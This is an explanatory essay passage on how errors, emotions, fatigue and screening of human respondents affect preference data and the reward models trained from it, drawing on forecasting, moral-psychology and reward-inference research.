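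Forecasting contests give the best evidence that some people are consistently better at answering questions than others. The US intelligence research agency IARPA ran one from 2011 to 2015, in which six teams assigned probabilities to hundreds of geopolitical events. The Good Judgment Project, led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won with the help of thousands of online volunteers. Each season lasted about nine months and had more than 100 questions, after which the project named the top 2% "superforecasters". Roughly 70% of them kept that status from one year to the next, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. Only about 2% would have kept it if the rankings had depended purely on luck.

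The project itself produced some of that stability. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (Mellers et al., 2015) reports that the best performers worked in elite teams, so their later accuracy reflects their surroundings as well as their talent. The project also gave some volunteers a short training programme. The paper concludes that superforecasters are "partly discovered and partly created", and adds that the strong incentives of a tournament bring out abilities that ordinary laboratory tasks miss. A respondent who is paid per comparison and never learns how well they did has no such incentive.

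Researchers identify superforecasters by comparing their forecasts with what happened, which can be recorded as 0 or 1. Over more than a hundred questions, luck mostly averages out, and comparing people on the same questions accounts for differences in difficulty. Researchers cannot identify the people who are best at answering value questions this way, because no later event settles whether, for example, a reply to a grieving person was kind. When a forecast's outcome is unknown or far off, researchers can use substitutes, such as scoring each forecast by its distance from the group's average. On a value question, such a score would penalise a thoughtful dissenter as heavily as a careless respondent.

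Researchers may still be able to score parts of a value question. For example, a respondent could state how likely they are to give the same answer after reading more about the subject, and a researcher could later check whether they do. This would measure how well people know the limits of their own judgement without assuming that any one answer about values is right.

### Is anyone better at value questions as such?

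In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that the order in which people read two moral cases affected professional philosophers about as much as it affected other people. This was their first test of whether philosophers resist such effects. If moral expertise exists, it should at least protect people from influences that they themselves would call irrelevant, such as order. Philosophers are natural candidates for this expertise because they train in argument, and many study moral puzzles for a living. Schwitzgebel and Cushman also mention earlier work in which philosophers did unusually well on simple mathematical problems with tempting wrong answers.

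Their 2015 experiment gave expertise a better chance to make a difference. Participants rated two versions of the trolley problem, in random order, from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). In one, someone flips a switch to turn a runaway boxcar away from five people and onto a track where it kills one. In the other, someone pushes a hiker into the boxcar's path or drops a person into it through a trapdoor. The switch case averaged 3.2 when people read it first and 4.2 when they read it second. The midpoint of the scale is 4, so reading the other version first moved the average rating from slightly good to slightly bad.

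Philosophers were no less susceptible to the effects of order and wording than other academics. Among professors who specialised in ethics, 26% gave the two cases the same rating when the switch case came first, compared with 56% when it came second. Among other philosophers, the figures were 42% and 52%. There were only 99 specialists, so their larger shift may be due to chance, but nothing suggests that specialising helped. People who said they were experts on these puzzles, or that they already had a stable opinion, showed effects at least as large. Half of the participants were told to reflect and to consider other versions of each case, and had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering. They took about twice as long as the others, but the effects were no smaller.

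Defenders of moral expertise can reply that this is the wrong test, because a rating given after a minute or two is closer to a first reaction. Philosophers do their real work over months, by arguing with colleagues and checking each judgement against general principles. The puzzles are also famous because the considerations on each side are finely balanced, so a small nudge should affect judgements about them most. One result from 2015 supports this reply. The order of the cases barely changed how many philosophers accepted the principle that it is worse to kill someone as a means than as a side effect (59% in one order and 62% in the other).

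Other results count against it. In 2012, order did shift philosophers' acceptance of that principle. In 2015, 32% of philosophers who had read about the trapdoor thought it morally better to do harm face to face than at a distance, compared with 22% of those who had read about the push. Daily Nous' *Philosophers, Concepts, and Cognitive Biases* quotes research with a similarly mixed result. Philosophers were better than psychology students at setting aside irrelevant associations of a word, but no less prone to the bias that skill should most protect against. Schwitzgebel and Cushman say they are still inclined to believe that enough expertise would make people hard to sway, though they have not found evidence of it yet.

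Even if the reply is right, it is a better defence of philosophers' considered arguments than of their quick choices. A developer who hires ethicists to make rapid comparisons is relying on quick judgements, and philosophers showed no advantage in those in these experiments. Ethicists could be more useful if they had days to spend on a question and wrote down their reasons.

### Trained staff and outside respondents

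AI developers can train their own respondents instead of relying on an academic discipline. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024) compared how two groups judged 209 pairs of replies from Baichuan2-13B, a language model from 2023. One group was made up of highly educated staff who had been through several rounds of specialised training, and the other was hired from the general public. Both groups judged whether the first reply in each pair was better than the second, worse, or equally good. They gave the same verdict on 70% of the pairs and opposite verdicts on 4.5%. On the remaining quarter, one group preferred one of the replies and the other judged them equally good.

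The comparison can't show that the 30% is the error rate of untrained people, because Yan and colleagues did not check the verdicts against known answers, although the prompts included mathematics and logic. They also did not report how often people in either group would have given the same verdict twice. People in the three-day retest changed nearly a third of their choices, so ordinary inconsistency could account for much of the gap between the groups, although the retest used a different task.

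Yan and colleagues also asked an AI grader, built mainly on GPT-4, to judge 85 of the pairs. It agreed with the trained staff on 64% and with the outsiders on 44%. The researchers chose these pairs because the two human groups tended to disagree on them, so the 64% isn't comparable with the 70% agreement between the human groups. They nevertheless compare the two figures and conclude that the AI was less consistent with the experts than the outsiders were. The AI may have agreed more with the trained staff because training made them more accurate, or because the staff and GPT-4 had learned similar conventions about what a good reply looks like.

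### What screening catches, and whom it excludes

Choosing respondents by ability is sensible for questions of fact. Questions with known answers can identify people who don't understand the subject, and a consistency test can catch many who click at random. In the Dutch study, only about 5% of the simulated random participants scored above 0.925, compared with more than half of the real ones. Neither kind of screen would remove the systematic errors that able people share. The wording of the disease problem swayed the philosophers, who would have passed most tests of education and reasoning.

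A stricter screen also changes whose values the model learns. Economists sometimes use a consistency score of 0.95 as the threshold for treating someone as rational. In the Dutch sample, 55% of people fell below it. Most people over 50 and most of the least educated would have failed, while most people under 50 and most of the best educated would have passed.

Suppose a developer recruits equal numbers of younger and older people, and 60% of the younger but only 40% of the older pass a screening test. Suppose 70% of older people and 30% of younger people prefer the more formal of two replies, whether or not they would pass. Opinion is evenly split among everyone recruited, but only 46% of those who pass prefer the formal reply. A reward model trained on their answers would learn a slight preference for informality that came entirely from the screening.

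Some of this selection happens before any formal test. In the Dutch experiment, people had to move a pointer along a line on a graph. About 27% of those aged 65 and over who logged in gave up before the end, compared with 3% of those under 35. The economists corrected for this statistically and found that the correction barely changed their estimates of who was consistent. But this doesn't show that the people who gave up had the same values as those who finished.

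The most hazardous way to screen people for value questions is to check whether they agree with someone else's answers. If Yan and colleagues had treated their trained staff as correct, they would have marked the outsiders wrong on 30% of the pairs, mostly because one group saw a tie where the other saw a difference. A developer who did this with questions about fairness or tact would drop people for disagreeing with the staff, and the agreement among those who remained would look like evidence of quality.

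A developer can avoid some of this by screening separately for each kind of question. Someone who fails a test on medicine should not judge which of two diagnoses is right, but they may be able to say which of two explanations would frighten a patient less. Before discarding answers to value questions from people who failed, the developer can compare them with the answers of people who passed. If the two groups consistently differ in the same direction, the screen is removing a point of view along with the mistakes.

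## How emotion changes answers about values

A respondent can pass every test of knowledge and consistency and still answer differently when upset. Suppose the respondent is comparing two replies to a man who has just lost his job, one of which mocks him. The respondent may be angry at the mockery, or still angry about an argument at breakfast. Psychologists call anger at the mockery an integral emotion, because it comes from what the respondent is judging, and anger left over from breakfast an incidental one.

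Suppose a respondent compares two replies, one of which is mocking, while still angry about an argument at breakfast. Anger from the argument is a source of error because it has no bearing on either reply. The respondent would not want it to count, and any answer it changes departs from their considered judgement. Anger at the mockery is harder to classify, because it may be how the respondent notices that the reply is cruel.

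### Experiments on carried-over emotion

Valdesolo and DeSteno (2006), in *Manipulations of Emotional Context Shape Moral Judgment*, showed 79 people five minutes of either television comedy or a documentary about a Spanish village. The participants then judged two versions of the trolley problem. In the footbridge version, someone pushes a large man into the trolley's path, and in the other, someone diverts the trolley. Ten of the 41 people who had seen the comedy approved of the push, compared with 3 of the 38 who had seen the documentary. The clips made no clear difference to judgments about diverting the trolley, which most people in both groups approved of. Valdesolo and DeSteno explain that amusement can offset some of the unpleasant feeling people get from the thought of pushing a man to his death, but that diverting the trolley provokes little such feeling.

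The result depends on about seven people. If the comedy had no effect, a gap this large would still appear about 7% of the time, according to an exact test on these counts. *Beyond Trolleyology* (Gawronski and Ng, 2024) offers some later support for the idea, reviewing work in which happy music made people less sensitive to moral norms.

Research on cleanliness shows that a small experiment can badly mislead. In 2008, Schnall, Benton and Harvey reported that people judge wrongdoing less harshly when they feel clean. In one experiment, participants unscrambled sentences containing either words about cleanliness or neutral words. In the other, they watched a disgusting film clip, then half of them washed their hands. Everyone rated the same six moral stories. *Does Cleanliness Influence Moral Judgments?* (Johnson, Cheung and Donnellan, 2014) repeated both experiments with the original materials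 and far more people. The effects below are differences between group averages, divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread) of individual ratings. Negative numbers mean that the "clean" group was more lenient.

| Experiment | People | Effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean words, original | 40 | −0.60 | −1.23 to 0.04 |
| Clean words, repeated | 208 | −0.01 | −0.28 to 0.26 |
| Hand-washing, original | 43 | −0.85 | −1.47 to −0.22 |
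| Hand-washing, repeated | 126 | 0.01 | −0.34 to 0.36 |

Defenders of the original finding object that many people in the repeat experiments gave the harshest possible ratings, which could hide a small effect. Schnall, writing for SPSP, a society of social psychologists, counted seven successful demonstrations, but five of them were her own. FORRT's *With a Clean Conscience*, an online record of attempts to repeat the study, lists three successes, three failures and one mixed result. That tally overstates the support for the original. One of the successes had only 60 participants, and Johnson and colleagues class it as uninformative because its estimate is compatible with no effect. Another, *Does cleanliness influence moral judgments?* (Huang, 2014), found the effect among people who put little effort into their answers. If that result held up, it would matter for hurried respondents, but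 an effect that depends on a particular group needs its own replication.

Researchers have tested disgust more often than any other carried-over emotion, using foul smells, bitter drinks and unpleasant films. Landy and Goodwin (2015) combined 50 studies in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?* and found that disgust made moral judgements harsher by 0.11 standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, a disgusted person would be harsher than a person in the control group about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if disgust had no effect.

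Even this estimate may be too high. The published studies averaged 0.17 and the unpublished ones 0.03, which suggests that journals favoured positive results. Landy and Goodwin corrected for this with a method called trim-and-fill. Small studies should scatter evenly on both sides of the true effect, so a gap on one side suggests missing results. The method fills the gap with mirror images of the studies on the other side. Adding ten studies this way lowered the estimate to −0.01, with an interval from −0.12 to 0.10. The method can overcorrect if small studies found larger effects for some other reason, such as stronger smells, but the average of the unpublished studies also suggests an effect near zero.

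Disgusting tastes and smells had seemed to affect moral judgment more than pictures or imagined scenes did. *Reexamining the Effect of Gustatory Disgust on Moral Judgment* describes a later test of the best-known taste experiment, in which 57 participants judged moral stories after a bitter, sweet or neutral drink. Eleven new studies, with 1,137 participants in total, gave little or no support to the idea that a bitter taste makes people judge more harshly.

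The evidence still supports a possible effect of amusement and, at most, a very small effect of disgust. Knobe (2024), in *Brief Changes to the Situation Don’t Have Much Impact on Judgments*, concludes more broadly that short-lived changes in feeling have little effect on people's judgements. This suggests that a respondent's passing bad mood probably won't change their answers much. It is weaker evidence about someone who is grieving, or who has read violent material for weeks, because brief experiments don't induce such feelings.

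Knobe suggests that emotions may instead shape people's views over years. *Re-evaluating moral disgust* (2019) reports that people with a lasting sensitivity to many kinds of feeling give more extreme judgements, on moral questions and others. If a developer averages scores from 0 to 100, these people will have more influence than less sensitive people, whereas everyone counts equally if the developer records only which reply each person preferred. But a lasting sensitivity is also part of who someone is, so the views that come with it may remain however much the person reflects.

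### Is emotion about the matter itself an error?

One view is that emotion distorts judgement even when it is provoked by the matter being judged, because feelings respond to features that people would not defend as important. Pushing a man off a footbridge and diverting a trolley towards him have the same outcome, but the push feels far worse. If the physical contact explains the difference, the feeling is a poor guide to what matters. Similarly, a respondent might reject an accurate reply about a serious diagnosis because it is painful to read.

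In the best-known theory behind this view, the psychologist Joshua Greene proposes that a fast emotional response leads people to reject the push, and that they approve of it only when slower reasoning overrides that response. Brain imaging offers some support, since dilemmas like the footbridge increase activity in areas associated with emotion. People who approve of the push also take longer to decide, as Valdesolo and DeSteno found again. But participants in the kidney experiments also took longer when they departed from their usual choice, so slowness may only mean that an answer is unusual for that person.

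A more direct test is to make reasoning easier or harder and see whether verdicts change. *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction* (Rehren, 2024) combined 68 such studies with 14,003 participants. Some experimenters hurried people, tired them or made them memorise patterns while they judged, and others told them to think carefully. The combined effect was in the direction Greene predicts but was not statistically significant. It was also not significant for dilemmas like the footbridge, where his theory should do best.

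The opposing view is that emotion is part of how people perceive what matters, so a respondent who feels nothing when a reply mocks a grieving person is less able to recognise what is wrong with it. Emotion Researcher's *Four Unwarranted Assumptions about the Role of Emotion in Moral Judgment* associates the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and the philosophers Shaun Nichols and Jesse Prinz with the position that emotion is deeply involved in moral judgement. Different emotions may also draw attention to different things. Horberg, Oveis and Keltner (2011), in *Emotions as Moral Amplifiers*, argue that each emotion strengthens particular moral judgements, depending on the assessment of the situation that is central to that emotion.

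The best evidence for this view comes from people who feel less than others. People with strong psychopathic traits, such as callousness and lack of remorse, are more likely to approve of the push. That could be because they care more about the five or less about killing the one. Researchers can separate these explanations by writing four versions of each dilemma, varying whether the action does more good than harm and whether a moral norm forbids or requires it. Gawronski and Ng combined the results and found that psychopathy had a correlation of −0.45 with sensitivity to norms and −0.15 with sensitivity to consequences, so people with these traits also paid slightly less attention to the greater good. In four other studies, people with more empathic concern were more sensitive to norms and no less sensitive to consequences.

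Gawronski and Ng found that people who reflected more had slightly more respect for norms, with a correlation of 0.12, and paid slightly more attention to consequences, with a correlation of 0.08. In three of the studies they review, asking people to think about their reasons made them more sensitive to norms, however long they took. This suggests that respect for norms is not only an emotional reflex, since reflection should weaken such a reflex.

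These findings weaken the claim that feeling less makes people judge better, but they don't show that people perceive anything through emotion. Psychopathy also involves lying and manipulation, so low emotion may not explain the whole correlation. Showing that emotional people follow norms more closely doesn't settle the matter either, because the dispute is partly about whether people should follow those norms. The feeling may even come after the judgement. Landy and Goodwin describe evidence that people feel disgust because they have already concluded that an act is wrong. If so, the disgust would neither distort nor inform the judgement.

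But a feeling can also come before any perception of wrongdoing. In an experiment described in Emotion Researcher, people who felt disgust under hypnosis while reading stories suspected characters who were doing something innocent, such as shopping for groceries. Since there was nothing wrong to perceive, the experiment shows that a feeling can seem like perception to the person who has it, which makes it risky to treat every strong reaction as evidence.

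For training data, it is most useful to ask whether respondents stand by an answer after learning what caused their feeling. Someone who recoils from a blunt diagnosis may change their mind on hearing that the patient asked for frankness, while someone who recoils from mockery probably will not. This test can separate reactions that people endorse from ones they would rather disregard, but it cannot produce a judgement free of emotion, because people also feel emotion when they reflect.

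### Emotional wording in AI replies

Warm wording does not reliably make people prefer a reply. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026) compared replies to 101 Reddit posts from people seeking support. Readers found replies from three language models more appropriate than replies from humans with a background in psychology, and more empathic by 0.37 to 0.45 standard deviations. In *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026), people preferred conversations that AI graders had scored as more empathic, and the preference grew with the difference in empathic quality. But *HumT DumT* (2025) found that in ordinary preference data, the preferred replies were less warm and about 4% less human-like in tone. This held within every topic, although people preferred more human-like greetings.

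The purpose of the reply may explain the difference. Someone asking for comfort needs warmth, so preferring a warm reply isn't an error. The same tone may get in the way of an answer about software. These studies also compared replies that differed in more than tone. To measure the effect of emotion itself, a researcher would have to write the same advice in a warm and a plain version and ask which is better. Flattering and alarming wording need the same test, which none of these three studies included. Without it, a developer can't tell whether people chose an alarming reply because it frightened them or because it correctly warned them of a danger.

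An experiment on harmful content comes closer to testing emotion about the matter being judged. In *Activating the Annotator* (2026), 60 people drew on their own lived experience before rating items for harm, and 44 others did not. The first group's average harm rating was 3.12, and the second group's was 2.78. The difference was at least as large among people without relevant experience (3.08 against 2.68) as among people with it (3.16 against 2.88). Recalling experience may have helped people notice harm, or it may have made them more inclined to rate anything as harmful. It brings back knowledge as well as feeling, so emotion may not explain the whole difference.

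### Fatigue and distress

Fatigue could make answers less careful without pushing them in any direction. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three people who labelled the sentiment of texts in successive batches. As the work went on, their average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 to between 1.7 and 1.9.

Runs of the same label can get longer even when people are still thinking about each text. Someone who uses three labels equally often, in random order, will produce runs of 1.5 on average. If 60% of the texts in a later batch deserve one label and the rest divide evenly between the other two, the average rises to about 1.8 without any fatigue. A stronger sign of fatigue is that runs of five or more became common for two of the three people in the same batches where agreement fell most steeply. However, these people were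 judging sentiment, not comparing AI replies.

Rehren's results give little reason to expect fatigue to shift moral verdicts in one direction. But they cannot rule it out, since two of the sleep-deprivation studies had only 26 and 37 participants. Rehren's results also concern average verdicts, which could stay the same even if each person became less consistent.

People can be wrong about how their feelings affect their answers. For *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), one annotator labelled examples of a rhetorical construction in research papers and found it more annoying each time they saw it. Yet they labelled about 17% of the examples "annoying" in the first half of the task and 18% in the second. One annotator's labels can't show what usually happens, but they are a reason not to assume that ratings change whenever mood does.

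Distressing material may affect who answers as well as how they answer. Annotators in *Annotator in the Loop* (2024) said that toxic content upset them and made them willing to work for less time, and that mixing in positive content helped. This finding doesn't establish that distress changed anyone's ratings. But if the people who find cruelty most upsetting leave first, the remaining answers will come from people it bothers less.

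Direct evidence about mood in AI feedback is harder to find. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that changes in a respondent's state distort their comparisons and, through them, the trained model. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) accounts for mood and fatigue when assigning work, but its annotators are simulated. Neither paper records people's moods as they compare AI replies to test whether their choices change with mood.

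### When emotional effects cancel out

Suppose someone asks an AI about a mole on their arm. Reply A is calm and accurate, and reply B is alarming and wrong. Respondents with nothing else on their minds place A ahead by 1 on the Bradley–Terry scale, so 73% choose it. Now suppose half of the respondents are cheerful and place A ahead by 3, while the other half are anxious and place it behind by 1. About 95% of the cheerful half and 27% of the anxious half will choose A, or 61% overall. However many people answer, the moods weaken the result without reversing it, because the gap that best fits a 61% majority is about 0.45. If respondents had scored the replies directly on the same scale, the average gap would still have been 1.

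If B's wording frightens everyone, A will seem worse than B by 1 to every respondent. Only 27% will choose A, and the reward model will learn to prefer the wrong reply. A mood that makes both replies look better by the same amount will not affect the comparison, though it would raise both scores if people rated each reply separately.

When something would push all annotators' answers in the same direction, developers can sometimes make its effects cancel out. An annotator for *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) noticed that after several highly subjective texts in a row, they gave the next text a lower subjectivity score than they otherwise might have. Each annotator read the texts in a different random order, so this effect didn't fall on the same texts for everyone, as it would have in a fixed order. Shuffling cannot remove the alarm in reply B, because everyone who judges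 the reply has to read it, and an AI system in training can learn to produce more replies like it.

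## What wrong answers do to the learned model

The gap that a reward model learns between two replies depends on how reliably people choose as well as on what they value. The rationality parameter β represents this reliability in the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r_A − r_B)))

If A's reward is 1 higher than B's, the share of people who choose A is 50% at β = 0, 62% at β = 0.5, 73% at β = 1 and 95% at β = 3. A developer who leaves β out of the formula is assuming it equals 1 for everyone.

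Only the product of β and the gap affects the choices. A gap of 2 at β = 0.5 produces the same 73% majority as a gap of 1 at β = 1. No matter how many people compare these two replies, their choices can't show whether they slightly prefer one reply or strongly prefer it but often choose the other by mistake.

### Random slips shrink the gaps

Suppose everyone prefers A to B, but each person clicks the wrong button 20% of the time. A then receives 80% of the choices, and the best-fitting gap is the log odds, ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. Without the errors, no finite gap would fit, because the formula never predicts a unanimous choice. The errors make people's agreement look weaker than it was, but the model still scores A higher.

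Slips shrink large gaps more than small ones. If people follow the formula with β = 1 and then misclick 20% of the time, the model learns a gap of 1 as 0.57 and a gap of 3 as 1.22. The better reply in each pair still scores higher, as long as people slip less than half the time. One advantage of 3 should clearly outweigh two advantages of 1, but in the learned scores they nearly tie, at 1.22 against 1.14.

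### Uneven care distorts the trade-offs

The distortion is worse when people answer some kinds of questions more carefully than others. Suppose a developer collects comparisons about courtesy and about medical accuracy, and the true gap between the better and worse replies is 1 on both topics. Careful respondents (β = 3) judge courtesy, and careless ones (β = 0.5) judge accuracy. A model that ignores β learns a gap of 3 for courtesy and 0.5 for accuracy, so it treats courtesy as six times as important.

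This does no harm when the AI system chooses between two equally accurate replies or two equally courteous ones. But suppose a reply gains 1 in courtesy and loses 2 in accuracy. It is worse by 1 overall, but the model scores it as better by 2 because it counts the courtesy gain as 3 and the accuracy loss as 1. More answers would make these wrong estimates more precise. If the respondents had been equally careless on both topics, both gaps would have shrunk by the same factor and the trade-off would have been right.

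β may differ sixfold between individuals. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, analysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 comparisons between two rotated bars, picking the one closer to a target angle. The experimenters had set the angles, so Xing knew the true gaps and could estimate each person's reliability, β, directly. The estimates ranged from 0.45 to 2.70. But some of that range may come from differences in eyesight, and two groups of respondents would usually differ less than the best and worst individuals.

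Careless answers also carry much less information. Xing shows that when two replies are close in value, the number of answers needed to tell which is better is proportional to 1/β², so respondents at β = 0.5 would have to give about 36 times as many answers as respondents at β = 3.

Some methods, such as the one in *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026), estimate each worker's reliability together with the scores. These methods work less well when each person answers questions on only one topic. The choices can then show who is more reliable within a topic, but not whether the people who judged accuracy, for example, were careless or accuracy mattered less to them.

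Uneven care can even reverse a ranking. In an example from Xing, the true scores of replies A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0. Suppose B and C are short lists that are easy to compare, while A is a dense paragraph whose merits take longer to notice:

| Comparison | True gap | β | Share choosing the better reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |
| A or C | 2 | 0.2 | 60% |
| B or C | 1 | 2 | 88% |

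The majority is right about every pair. But when each pair comes up equally often, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks replies by the share of their comparisons they win. A wins 60%, while B wins 64% because it beats C so easily. So the reward model scores B highest, although most people prefer A to B.

Researchers can test for choices like these. If a single score per reply explained them, the log odds of A over B and of B over C would add up to the log odds of A over C. In the example they add up to 2.4, but the log odds of A over C are only 0.4. Xing looked for such mismatches in 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two language models. Mismatches made up 4.2% of the variation in the log odds, compared with an average of 2.5% in simulations where only chance produced them. Chance alone would produce a share that high less than 1% of the time.

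Despite the mismatches, the best single set of scores still predicted the votes almost as well as possible. The evidence also weakened when Xing counted ties as half a win for each side. The votes pool many users and prompts, so differences between people or topics could have caused the mismatches even if no one's attention lapsed.

### Shared errors survive a majority vote

Developers often ask several people the same question and keep the majority answer. Suppose each of three people has a 60% chance of being right, independently of the others. All three are right 21.6% of the time and exactly two are right 43.2% of the time, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time. If each person has only a 40% chance of being right, the majority is right 35.2% of the time, which is worse than asking one person.

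The difference grows with the size of the group. With 101 people, the majority is right about 98% of the time in the first case and about 2% in the second. The Marquis de Condorcet published the general result, now known as Condorcet's jury theorem, in 1785. When people judge independently, the majority of a large enough group is almost certain to be right if each person is right more than half the time, and almost certain to be wrong if each is right less than half the time.

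Average accuracy can hide this problem. Suppose people are right 75% of the time on two-thirds of the questions, but only 30% of the time on the rest because something about those questions misleads them. Their average is 60%. Adding voters makes the majority answer to the misleading questions worse, so the overall share of right answers levels off at about two-thirds. A developer who saw only the 60% average might expect a large vote to be right close to 100% of the time.

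Condorcet's theorem also fails when people tend to make the same mistakes. If three respondents check a medical claim on the same unreliable website, their agreement is hardly better evidence than one person's answer.

In the formula, people who are usually wrong about a question have a negative β. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) allows for this with a reliability that depends on context and can fall below zero, meaning that people tend to prefer the worse reply. But a β of −1 with A ahead by 1 predicts the same choices as a β of 1 with B ahead by 1, so we can't tell from choices alone whether a group values B more, or values A more but usually picks B by mistake.

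### Behaviour alone cannot reveal values

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turn this ambiguity into a general argument. They describe a person as a reward function, which represents what the person values, and a planner, which turns those values into behaviour and contains all of the person's skill, bias and error. An observer sees only the behaviour and has to infer both parts.

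An observer can't infer a person's reward function from their behaviour without further assumptions. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner (a rule that turns a reward function into behaviour) connects the two, because a planner can ignore the reward function and still produce the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so more observation can't help. An AI system that picks one of the possible reward functions and acts on it may fall short of what the person wants by at least half the maximum possible shortfall.

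Consider a respondent who always picks the longer of two replies:

| What the respondent values | How they choose |
|---|---|
| Length | They pick what they value |
| Brevity | They pick the opposite of what they value |
| Nothing | They pick the longer reply out of habit |
| Accuracy | They mistake length for thoroughness |

All four explanations predict the same answer to every future comparison, but a system would write very different replies depending on which one it acted on. Most people would find the last explanation the most believable.

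When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often choose the simplest, a rule called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair. The first three explanations are close to the shortest possible, because each needs only a description of the behaviour and a line or two of code. An explanation that people would accept is probably longer, since it has to specify when length misleads the respondent and by how much. Occam's razor would therefore favour the wrong explanations.

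Favouring simple explanations also doesn't rule out the exact opposite of a person's values. Reversing both the respondent's values and the planner in the believable explanation leaves the behaviour unchanged, because the two reversals cancel out, and it makes the program barely longer.

Some parts of this argument are better supported than others. The claim that any reward function can fit any behaviour has a one-line proof. The results about the simplest pairs hold for programming languages in which operations such as reversing a sign are short. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that believable explanations are longer, and support this with examples. In one experiment, thinking of the last digits of their social security number changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person's biases would have to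 include many such details.

### What assumptions and other data can add

Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people work out what others want all the time. Nobody concludes, for example, that a driver who skids on ice wanted to crash. They say this works because people already share beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as a mistake. They call these beliefs normative assumptions and argue that a learning system needs some too. Their result rules out only methods that use behaviour alone, so the dispute is about how much a developer has to assume.

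The usual assumption is that people choose what they value, with random error. This lets us infer definite values from their choices, but if a respondent always picks the longer reply, we would infer that they value length, even if those choices are mistakes.

A weaker assumption is that β is never negative, which rules out people who systematically pursue the opposite of what they want. But Xing proves that any set of scores can still fit the choices if people can also have a default tendency, such as favouring the reply on the left or the one in a familiar format. If the developer also assumes that there are no default tendencies, each majority shows which reply in the pair is better. The size of the gap between their scores remains unknown, because a different β for each pair could explain any size.

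A developer could also try to learn people's biases from data. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) reports that Shah and colleagues tried this in 2019 with behaviour from several similar tasks, and concluded that it was difficult without prior knowledge of the biases. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) reports that the benefit over assuming random error was very limited. Shah and colleagues attributed this to the brittleness of their deep-learning model, so a better model might bring a larger benefit.

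Questions with known answers are more promising. If respondents pick the longer reply even when the shorter one is correct, they probably mistake length for quality. This conclusion assumes that they wanted the correct answer, which is easy to accept for a question of fact. The same bias is less certain in their answers about fairness or kindness, where they might want a longer explanation.

Response times can help show whether people are split because two replies are about equally good or because the difference is hard to see. In the experiment with the bars, people took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close to the target and 1.4 seconds when the gap was largest. Xing found that a single choice carried almost no information about the size of the gap, while the response time carried a little. But people may also hesitate because a reply is long or upsetting, so a developer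 would have to assume such delays are rare or correct for them.

Asking people to rank several replies addresses disagreement, not error. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a proof that choices between two replies can't reveal the mix of preferences among people who differ, and that revealing it requires rankings of three or more replies. But someone who mistakes length for accuracy will make the same mistake in a ranking.

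Asking people whether they made a mistake doesn't avoid the problem, because their answer is also behaviour that needs interpreting. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people's views of their own values shift with the order of the questions, and that people sometimes change their minds about what is rational after hearing an argument. Still, if a respondent withdraws their choice after learning that a reply was padded, the withdrawal is much better evidence than the original click, provided the developer trusts what people say after learning more. The same assumption makes considered judgement a useful standard.

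### How much a wrong model of the person matters

Any assumption about how people make mistakes will be partly wrong, so it matters how much damage a small error in it does. Hong and colleagues studied this for systems that infer a person's goal by watching what they do instead of asking them for comparisons. They measured how far the person's behaviour was from the assumed behaviour, and how far the inferred reward was from the true one.

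Hong and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, a person could behave almost exactly as the model assumes but have a true reward very far from the inferred one. This holds for any set of observed actions drawn from a continuous range, such as steering angles. They construct this person by changing the behaviour only at the actions in the data, and they argue that real people are unlikely to be like this.

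Under a milder condition, the expected squared error in the inferred reward is at most a constant times the average error in the model of the person, so halving the model's error halves this limit. The condition is roughly that making an option more valuable never makes a person less inclined to choose it. For example, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla will not switch to vanilla because the chocolate gets better. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem where the condition fails.

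Their experiments support the more hopeful result. In small grid worlds and a game about landing a spacecraft, they simulated people who were short-sighted, still learning, or wrong about how their actions worked. Small errors in the model of the person led to small errors in the learned reward. They also recorded 10 people playing the landing game, who often crashed because they misjudged gravity. As the model of the player became more like these people, the estimate of where they were trying to land improved steadily.

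This doesn't answer Armstrong and Mindermann, because Hong and colleagues assume that a correct model of the person would lead to one correct reward. To use their result, a developer would also have to know that a change to the model has brought it closer to real people. Better predictions of behaviour can't establish that on their own, since a model that reverses both the planner and the values predicts behaviour equally well.

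Chan and colleagues give a more pessimistic result for the usual assumption that people make only random errors. They simulated people with various biases and inferred their rewards under that assumption. The results were sometimes worse than ignoring the behaviour and keeping the initial guess. This is compatible with the proportional limit, because a short-sighted person can behave very differently from a far-sighted person who makes random errors. In many cases, getting the type of bias right was enough. Assuming the wrong degree of short-sightedness, or even a different form of it, still worked better than assuming random error.

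When the model of the person is correct, irrational behaviour can reveal more about their values than rational behaviour. Chan and colleagues simulated drivers merging into traffic, with four possible levels of concern for speed. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way at every level, so their behaviour revealed almost nothing about how much they cared. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead swerved off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed. Their behaviour narrowed the four possibilities to the equivalent of about two.

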